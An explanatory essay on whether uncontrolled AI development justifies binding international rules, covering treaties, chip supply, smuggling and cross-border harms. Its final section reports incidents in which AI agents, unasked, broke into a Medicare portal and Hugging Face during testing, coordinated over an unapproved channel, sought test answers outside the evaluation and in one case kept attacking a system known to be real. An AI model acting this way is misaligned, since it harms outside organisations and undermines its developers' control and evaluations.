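# Whether uncontrolled AI development in some jurisdictions justifies binding international governance

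## What is the argument, and what would it bind states to do?

International governance of artificial intelligence is the rules, standards and institutions through which states try to manage AI together. Most of it is voluntary, and until recently few governments paid it much attention. In the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Many of those speeches reflected the question of whether voluntary cooperation is enough. AI laboratories operate under national governments. If some of those governments do not control dangerous development, people in other countries may suffer the consequences, and many conclude that states should therefore bind themselves to common, enforceable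 rules.

A jurisdiction is a territory, or a set of persons and activities, to which one state's law applies. An uncontrolled jurisdiction is one whose government does not effectively constrain dangerous AI development, because it is unwilling or unable to, or because it profits from not doing so. The debate is mainly about frontier models, the AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Developers train these models on vast quantities of data, using thousands of specialised chips. Compute is the computing power this takes, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how the model responds to any input.

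Compute and weights pose different problems for a government. Chips fill buildings and draw electricity on a scale that is hard to hide. Weights are a file that someone can copy or steal. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone in any country with suitable hardware can then run or alter these open-weight models.

### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the case for binding rules has five premises:

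1. Someone can develop dangerous AI in a place where no government controls the work.
2. The harm from that AI crosses borders.
3. The caution of other states cannot offset it.
4. No state can stop the development alone.
5. Measures short of binding rules fail.

Therefore, states should accept binding, enforced rules.

Each step can fail independently of the others. Step 1 fails if the work needs resources that only well-governed states have. Step 2 fails for the many AI harms that stay within one country. If a ministry uses a faulty model to refuse benefits, for example, it harms its own residents, and neighbouring states need no treaty to protect themselves. Steps 3 and 4 concern different powers. Step 3 concerns whether a careful state can protect itself by acting within its own borders, for instance by hardening its networks or keeping its own laboratories ahead of reckless ones. Step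 4 concerns whether that state can stop the work at its source, for instance because it controls the supply of chips. A state with either power might manage without a universal rule. Step 5 fails if export controls, agreements among a few states or enforcement of existing law would be enough.

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, disputes step 5 of the argument. He objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on undisturbed. He says the European Union and the US government could already hold the leading developers to account under laws against computer intrusion and European legislation, and that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible conduct. The objection is serious where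 laws and courts exist and only the will to use them is missing. It is much weaker for development in a country that has no such laws, or no authority able to apply them.

Even if all five steps hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. It also requires that binding rules would succeed where the lesser measures failed, and that their burdens would be smaller than the danger they remove. Moreover, the steps support the conclusion only jointly. Someone who gives each step a probability of 80 per cent, supposing the earlier ones true, should give all five together about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). That may still be enough, since states insure themselves against far less probable disasters, but the case then depends heavily on how grave the harm would be and how much of it the rules would prevent.

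Official statements seldom contain the whole argument. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, came close in September 2026 when he wrote that "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. He goes straight from step 2 to a conclusion, and the cooperation he calls for may be entirely voluntary. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, reasons more fully in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. It names the deliberate misuse of powerful systems and the loss of human control over autonomous ones, and infers that governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe unless they cooperate. This covers steps 2 and 4, and the think tank does propose a treaty. A reader who accepts both steps could still prefer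 a weaker arrangement, because the choice between that and a treaty belongs to step 5.

### Havens, weak states and leading powers

The phrase "uncontrolled jurisdiction" covers three quite different kinds of state. The first is a regulatory haven, a small state that attracts AI companies with laxer rules, much as some states attract shipping registrations or corporate profits. The second is a state too weak to regulate. Its government might want to supervise a dangerous laboratory but lacks the inspectors and expertise, or does not control the area where the laboratory stands. The third is a leading AI power that could regulate its developers but chooses not to.

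The leading AI power matters more than havens or weak states, because the most capable models and the companies that build them are already there. The incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 involved models from three developers headquartered in the United States. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that some of their models had hacked other organisations during testing, The Straits Times reported. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister revealed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

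Whether that makes the United States an uncontrolled jurisdiction is a matter of degree. American law forbids computer intrusion, as Spielkamp assumes in objecting, and the companies themselves disclosed several of the incidents. But the definition depends on effective constraint, and a law doesn't effectively constrain companies if prosecutors don't use it.

These kinds of state need different remedies. A haven depends on foreign customers, capital and chips, so other states can put pressure on it. A weak state may need money and trained staff more than an obligation, since a duty it cannot perform changes little. A leading power has staff and money, and outsiders have little leverage over it. It will usually come under a common rule only if it agrees to, so binding governance is hardest to obtain where the argument for it is most pressing.

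### What makes a rule binding

A binding rule is an obligation under international law. A state that breaches it is legally responsible and must stop the breach and make good the damage. Such rules mostly address states, so a treaty would affect OpenAI or any other company only through the national law a government passes to implement it. A binding treaty on frontier AI would therefore oblige each state to take domestic measures, such as requiring tests before a developer releases a model, reporting serious accidents to other governments, banning some kinds of development, or admitting inspectors. Draft treaties differ considerably in which of these measures they include.

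States can take on binding obligations in several ways. The most common is the treaty, a written agreement that binds only the states that consent to it. After signing, a state normally has to ratify the treaty before it is bound, and the treaty must also have entered into force, which often requires a minimum number of ratifications. Most treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice.

Customary international law can bind states that have signed no treaty. It arises when states generally follow a practice and do so because they regard it as legally required. It then binds all states except those that objected persistently while the rule was forming. Custom suits conduct that has been repeated over a long time, and frontier AI is too new to have produced a custom of its own. Older customary duties may still apply to it, such as the duty not to let one's territory become a source of serious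 damage to others.

The UN Security Council offers a faster way. Under the UN Charter, all members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, including members that had no vote on them. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are both permanent members, so the Council can bind a haven or a weak state against its will, but not either of them. On 23 September 2026, the Council held what the Center on International Cooperation describes as its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. The meeting was a briefing, which creates no obligation, and the US representative warned there against any drift towards "global governance".

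Everything else is soft law, meaning declarations, standards and pledges that states or firms adopt without legal obligation. The best-known example is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which both the United States and China joined. Data Center Knowledge's *Global adversaries and allies reach first agreement on containing AI risks* quotes its description of AI risks as "inherently international in nature". A government that ignores such a text may lose credibility with its partners, but other states gain no legal claim against it. Soft law can still lead to binding law. Legislators copy standards into national statutes, and a declaration that states follow can become evidence of an emerging custom.

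The argument is for rules that are enforced as well as binding. Much of international law binds states even though no court can hear a complaint and no body can impose a penalty. The International Court of Justice, for example, can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. A binding AI treaty could likewise leave its parties able only to protest when one of them breaks it.

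### The law in late 2026

No treaty in force limits the development of frontier models. The nearest thing to binding control is the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, carry out its own evaluations, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

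These powers reach far beyond Europe, since few large developers want to give up the European market. But the duties depend on access to that market, so a laboratory that uses its model only for its own purposes outside the EU largely escapes them. The Act also places no obligation on governments outside the Union.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* described it as the first legally binding international treaty on the use of AI and reported that eleven non-member states, including the United States, helped draft it. The convention addresses human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public authorities and private companies acting on their behalf, and gives governments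 more latitude over the rest of the private sector. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, so a state could comply fully without limiting which systems a laboratory trains.

The convention also may not bind anyone yet. It enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The European Parliament approved EU participation by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but the member states' governments still had to give final approval through the Council of the EU, according to sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* reported that North Macedonia had signed and planned a legal review before ratifying. Neither outlet mentioned that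 the convention had entered into force, and a signature alone does not make a state a party.

Campaigners have asked for much more. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable prohibitions with strong enforcement. Governments had announced no such agreement by early November.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued the year's most prominent intergovernmental appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) makes three demands. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate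 common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. UN member states, starting from existing bodies, should "explore creating an international institution" that could write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and convene governments once a model crosses a capability threshold.

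Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The proposal's wording is much more cautious than that comparison. The signatories ask states only to explore creating an institution. If a model crossed a threshold, a meeting would follow, but nothing in the text would oblige anyone to halt a training run.

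Some news reports made the Call sound stronger than it is. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) wrote of "binding safety measures", and cash.ch wrote that the new institution would set binding standards. The Call never uses the word "binding". It uses "mandatory" once, in its demand to companies, to describe tests under the companies' own protocols. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) correctly reported that the statement is not a binding regulation, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the Call and repeated its proposal that member states explore such an institution, but his endorsement gives it no legal force.

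Press counts of the signatories also differ. The published list has 22 names, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, so it represents 20 countries and the Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 21 countries and the Commission, perhaps by counting every national leader as a country. Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, which also starts from 21. The total by late October was therefore 29 or 30 countries. A figure of 31 also circulates, but that is the number of countries whose leaders joined an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, as caleaeuropeana.ro's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică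 externă și de securitate* (2026) reported from the Norwegian government's account.

The United States and China had not signed at the time of any of these counts. Britain, France, Japan and India had also not signed at the launch.

At the leaders' October meeting, Wong suggested that interested countries begin with a trial programme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses, modelled on the system in international aviation. He presented it as a way to build confidence before any wider framework.

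French President Emmanuel Macron then hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced another declaration, and this time companies signed alongside governments. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. She also noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, that the text contains no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak.

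The signatories in Paris affirmed, almost word for word, step 4 of the argument, which is that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. They also recognised that the law should determine who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The developers among them promised to disclose known risks and to maintain the ability to shut down their models, even during training. But the commitment on safety standards is to comply with those that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. In a country with no such standards, that commitment requires nothing, and the argument for binding rules starts from this situation.

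## Where could dangerous AI be developed without effective control?

Training a frontier model takes more chips, electricity and money than most countries have. Whether someone could develop dangerous AI where no government controls the work therefore depends on where those resources are and how easily developers can move them.

### Who has the chips

The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and its share is growing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates national shares from customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that this is possible because manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself, and roughly 18 per cent to all other countries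 together. Epoch's yearly figures, relayed in Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *Chart of the Week*, put the American share of new compute at 60 to 63 per cent in 2022–2024 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

China's position is harder to measure. 何 reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but that many are weaker models. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems and China's infrastructure is opaque.

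An AI chip may be in a different country from its owner or user. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Owners also rent chips to others, and Anthropic and OpenAI get most of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*.

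In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compare the positions that countries hold in the AI supply chain through their companies with those they hold through their territory. Switzerland holds nine through its companies and one through its territory, while Vietnam holds one through its companies and four through its territory. They add that neither connection alone establishes that a government is in control. If a Chinese company trained a model in Malaysia, on chips rented from a Singaporean company that had bought them from an American manufacturer, four governments would have some legal authority over the work, and each might leave the supervision to the others.

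Hardly any country could escape this dependence by making its own chips. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's products account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China is the main exception, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 worldwide, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). A haven or a weak state therefore has to buy, rent or smuggle its chips, or invite a foreign company that already has them.

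### What a frontier run needs

The cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch data in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A training programme now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and projections for late 2027 range from $1 billion to $3 billion per model. Belfield projected that a training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power.

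A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, fifty times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take roughly 160,000 H100s 90 days. The H100, an Nvidia chip, is the usual unit for such estimates and performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. Assuming developers achieve 40 per cent of that in practice, each chip completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the run would draw about 225 megawatts.

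*Sovereign by necessity?* puts the capital cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion. At that price, a newcomer would spend about $9 billion to build a site for this run. An established company pays far less per run because it spreads the cost of the hardware over years of other work. A developer without billions to invest must therefore find someone willing to rent it compute. Epoch AI finds that a large part of the world's AI compute lies outside the leading laboratories, so in principle there is plenty to rent.

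### Data centres built abroad

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts nearly 24 gigawatts of announced capacity in six countries, including 5 in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. It projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11 per cent of global compute by the end of the decade. Many of these projects may be scaled back or delayed, but the 225-megawatt run would need only about 1 per cent of the announced capacity.

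A company can train an AI model almost anywhere and move the weights afterwards, but it wants the servers that answer users' questions to be near those users, because even small delays matter. Heather West of the consultancy Eurasia Group explains this in GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers*. Trinidad and Tobago, a country of 1.5 million people with natural gas and several undersea cables, has signed agreements with American companies that prepare the way for data centres there. Costa Rica and Mauritius also hope to attract them. GZERO Media compares these efforts to how small countries once competed for banks by offering favourable tax rules.

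American companies are already building data centres in Latin America. Installed capacity in Mexico rose by 142 per cent between 2024 and 2026, with Microsoft and Amazon among the investors, and Google announced a centre in Uruguay worth about 850 million dollars, according to The New Republic. In 2025, Mexico did not require data centres to report their electricity consumption. Without that information, a government would have trouble noticing a large training run. But these sites belong to American companies, which the United States can regulate wherever their servers are, so weak oversight in Mexico matters mainly if American oversight is also weak.

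Malaysia is the best-documented case of developers going abroad for something they cannot get at home. The United States forbids the export of its best chips to China, so Chinese companies rent them in Malaysian data centres, mostly in the state of Johor. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access would supply about 24 per cent of China's compute by the end of the year. About three quarters of the foreign data centres involved were in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the share at roughly a fifth. It also estimates that rented chips provide a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models, because they are in larger clusters than the chips made in China. These estimates are uncertain. Cloud companies rarely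 disclose their customers, and in April ChinaTalk had put the remote share of all Chinese compute at more than a third.

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to close this route. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more compute than about 760 H100s provide. Analysts expect Malaysia to lose the most investment, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. The rule shows that Malaysia's data-centre business depends on American permission. But apart from an exemption for systems that recommend content, the rule depends on who the customer is. It sets no safety standard for what anyone trains, so a reckless developer of another nationality could rent the same machines.

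### Whether lax rules would sell

A government that wanted to become a haven for AI training would have to offer more than an absence of rules. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in compute among 85 countries. Each country's production cost depends on electricity, hardware and the data centre. The model adds a cost for distance, since slow connections make a service less useful, and a premium for distrust between the buyer's country and the seller's.

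Hardware makes up about 90 per cent of the cost of producing compute, and its price is much the same everywhere. Production costs therefore differ between countries by only 12 to 20 per cent, and small obstacles can cancel the advantage of cheap power. If a country produced compute 15 per cent more cheaply than its rival, but distrust added 20 per cent to the cost for buyers, its compute would be 2 per cent more expensive (0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02).

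Borrowing costs have a similar effect. If a locally financed operator in a developing country pays ten percentage points more for capital than a large Western cloud company, each chip-hour costs about $0.29 more, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Kyrgyzstan, the cheapest producer in the model, has 5 megawatts of installed capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Lokshin concludes that the limiting factor is institutional credibility, which includes stable regulation, enforceable data rules, reliable power contracts and good relations with the buyers' governments.

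Lawless countries are unlikely havens for AI development, because an investor who puts billions of dollars of chips in a country needs to know that nobody will seize them or cut off the power. But a country can protect investors well and still leave AI development alone, just as some offshore financial centres combine dependable courts with light supervision. If moving abroad changes the cost of compute by 20 per cent at most, a developer who expects strict safety rules at home to cost more than that could gain by moving to such a country.

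The model also describes countries that sell compute to foreigners. A government that trains models for its own use, or a developer that no reputable compute provider will accept, doesn't need the trust of Western customers, though it still needs the chips.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a different model, which estimates how profitable a data centre would be in each country, and finds that the wait for a power connection matters most. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than 500 million dollars over its life. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest because large projects move fastest there. With a one-year delay, the United States falls to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

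Such delays are becoming more likely. The New Republic reported that New York's governor signed a one-year moratorium on new data centres of the largest type in July 2026, and that the governor of Texas halted new ones on 3 August until regulators had audited the industry. The resulting pressure to build abroad comes from local anger about electricity prices and water rather than from AI safety rules. In this model, that pressure would send much of the work to Finland or Canada, whose governments can supervise it.

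At a press briefing on 20 November 2026, President Trump said that the United States would not let its companies build data centres in other countries, but also that companies could do so and would face "a tremendous tax" (Gulf News, *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*). He gave no details of enforcement and had not yet told his own officials about the plan (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). The threat may have little effect, because only Congress can impose taxes (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas*, citing Tom's Hardware) and his administration also runs a programme to promote American AI infrastructure abroad.

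If it did take effect, more training would happen under American law, but Trump's stated aim is to keep China from controlling data centres. Moving a training run from Trinidad to Texas improves control over it only if American authorities supervise the developer.

### Smuggled chips

Some chips reach China despite the export ban. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

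Epoch estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. It collected public allegations about chips that had left legal supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in all, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. It also estimated sales on China's grey market from the number of vendors and the size of their deals, which gives a median of about 700,000. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected, since Epoch considers detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent.

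Earlier estimates are compatible with Epoch's, but they don't independently confirm it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and its method inspired Epoch's calculation of the grey market. An analyst at ChinaTalk started from the think tank's number and reached 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. Trade statistics provide separate evidence. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

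The median estimate is about four times the 160,000 chips in the calculation above. But a frontier run needs its chips in one place or a few well-connected ones, and many of the reported deals involved only a few hundred chips each. China also has wealthy buyers and skilled engineers. Its experience shows that a supplier cannot fully exclude a large, determined country, but it is weak evidence about small countries, where an order for 100,000 chips would stand out.

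### Many sites, ships and satellites

Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips must constantly exchange results over very fast connections. Some newer methods let each group of chips work alone for longer between exchanges, so a developer can spread a run over several sites. Belfield, whose proposals rely on training being large and visible, concedes that advances in distributed training would weaken the case for them. Spreading a run makes each site smaller, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations, and the slower connections usually make training somewhat less efficient. The new American rule applies to Chinese customers at 760 chips per site. A run on 160,000 chips spread over a hundred sites would still need 1,600 at each, well above that threshold, but a run on 6,000 chips could stay below it by using ten sites of 600.

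A developer might also try to leave national territory, but some law still applies at sea and in space. On the high seas, a ship is under the law of the state whose flag it flies, so an owner who chooses a flag with light rules can operate with almost no legal control. Within 200 nautical miles of land, the coastal state has jurisdiction over artificial islands and over fixed installations built for economic purposes. A satellite remains under the jurisdiction of the state that registers it, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliges governments to authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space.

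The engineering is much harder in orbit. The International Space Station's solar arrays supply roughly 0.1 megawatts, and the 225-megawatt run would need more than 2,000 times as much. Power is less of an obstacle at sea, since floating power stations of that size exist. But the ship's owner would still have to obtain 160,000 chips from the same few suppliers, and would save little money, because hardware makes up most of the cost in any location. For now, a laboratory that wants to avoid supervision would find it easier to rent a building in a permissive country.

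### How quickly the barrier falls

All these routes look difficult for a training run at today's frontier, but they become easier as researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less compute. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. At that rate, rounded to threefold, a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ in three years (5 × 10²⁶ divided by 3³). This is close to the 2 × 10²⁵ that Belfield gives for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

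The result depends heavily on the rate. If the halving time were twelve months, the requirement would fall only eightfold in three years, to about 6.3 × 10²⁵. If it fell sixfold each year, a faster rate that is assumed here, not measured, it would reach 2.3 × 10²⁴ over the same period. The table uses the same assumptions about chips and power as before.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Operations after three years | H100s for a 90-day run | Power |
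|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| Threefold | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6,000 | 8 MW |
| Sixfold | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 740 | 1 MW |

At the threefold rate, the run would still exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after three years. At the sixfold rate, it would drop below the threshold after a little over two years. It would also fit into Kyrgyzstan's present 5 megawatts and need slightly fewer chips than the American limit of about 760. Chips are also becoming more plentiful. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth and the threefold fall both continued for three years, the run's share of new supply would shrink about 420-fold.

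An outsider may not keep pace with these averages. Companies keep many of their best methods secret, some improvements may work only in very large runs, and a new laboratory needs data and experienced engineers as well as chips. Leading developers will also have advanced in the meantime. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a determined state as able to "always build last year's model". That lag is reassuring if danger depends on having the most capable model, because careful developers would have better ones for defence, but much less so if a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, for instance once it can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.

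Open-weight models greatly shorten the wait for advanced capabilities. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the best closed models. The estimate is for general capability, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter, and companies may stop publishing their strongest models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model skips the original training run and can remove many of its safeguards with a little further training. Serving millions of users or running many thousands of copies at once still takes a large data centre, but a small group with a few servers could use a model in almost any country. The government of the country where the publishing company is based is best placed to prevent this, but it has to act before the release because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

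## How would harm from AI built in one country reach the others?

Some ordinary AI harms already cross borders. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, an American company, because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. Tran also imagines a Southeast Asian company whose medical chatbot uses an American open-weight model and gives patients wrong advice. The victims in such cases are identifiable and their losses are limited, so insurance can often cover the losses even when it is unclear which country's law applies. The case for binding rules depends on harm too large for any one state to repair, and Tran acknowledges that experts dispute how likely such harm is.

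Harm could cross borders in four main ways. AI agents could break into foreign computers on their own, people could use models to attack those computers, models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or an AI system could escape everyone's control. The first two have already caused harm, though the known damage from AI agents acting on their own has been modest. The public evidence on weapons comes mainly from tests, and a lasting loss of control is conjecture.

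### AI agents on foreign computers

An AI agent is a model with access to tools such as a web browser, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Because agents work online, their harms can easily cross borders, as Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* explains. A web server in Canberra, for example, answers requests from Texas as readily as requests from Sydney.

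The clearest example is the breach of an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June 2026, Canberra time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

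The damage was small. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". But nobody had asked the agent to attack anything. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggested this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a New York Times report of at least four more incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to hack government and university websites without being told to.

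The July intrusion into Hugging Face was much larger. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and some of the agents went looking for the answers outside the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events and unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first disclosure that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face is an American company, so the incident was largely domestic, but the agents chose it because it might hold the test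 answers, not because of its nationality.

Anthropic then searched its own records and published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of 141,006 test runs, a model gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but even a rate that low can produce many incidents at a large laboratory. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, although the two companies' runs are not directly comparable.

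In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, a model published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The model had not chosen those systems, which could have been in any country. Anthropic mainly blames a configuration error. It had told the models they had no internet access when they did, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. However, one model continued its attack after recognising the target was real.

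Most of the victims learned of the breach from the developer, sometimes months later:

| Breach | When it began | When the developer found it | When the victim knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | By 16 July |
| Anthropic's three cases | April, for the earliest | 24 July | 27 July, for the two organisations Anthropic reached |

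Only Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, and its staff could not tell which model had carried it out. To notify the Australian agency that runs Medicare, OpenAI wrote to an email address for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days later.

Border controls would have stopped little of this. A government can filter foreign internet traffic, but an agent's requests can look much like anyone else's, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly through other companies' services. Laws on which AI products may enter a market would not have helped either, because the main model in the July attack was a research model for internal use only, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make such attacks more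 than a hundred times less likely. So other countries needed protection from what OpenAI did inside its own laboratory.

On 10 November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese presented 18 recommendations, including compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents and a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm, as Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reported. Australia can pass such a law alone, but it could punish a company abroad only if the company had staff or assets in Australia or the company's home government helped.

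### Criminals and foreign governments

People can also deliberately use AI against foreign targets. On 16 November 2026, Google reported that hackers had built AI agents that found software flaws and worked out how to exploit them without human involvement. The hackers attacked French media, entertainment and education websites. Google thought this was probably the first fully automated cyberattack, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026). The agents at Hugging Face had also acted without human direction, but nobody had intended a crime in that case.

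24 часа's *Google* called the hackers a Russian group on the evidence that their technical documentation was in Russian, a language that millions of people outside Russia also use. A victim's government often cannot tell which country an attack came from, which makes it hard to apply a rule that holds states answerable for attacks from their territory.

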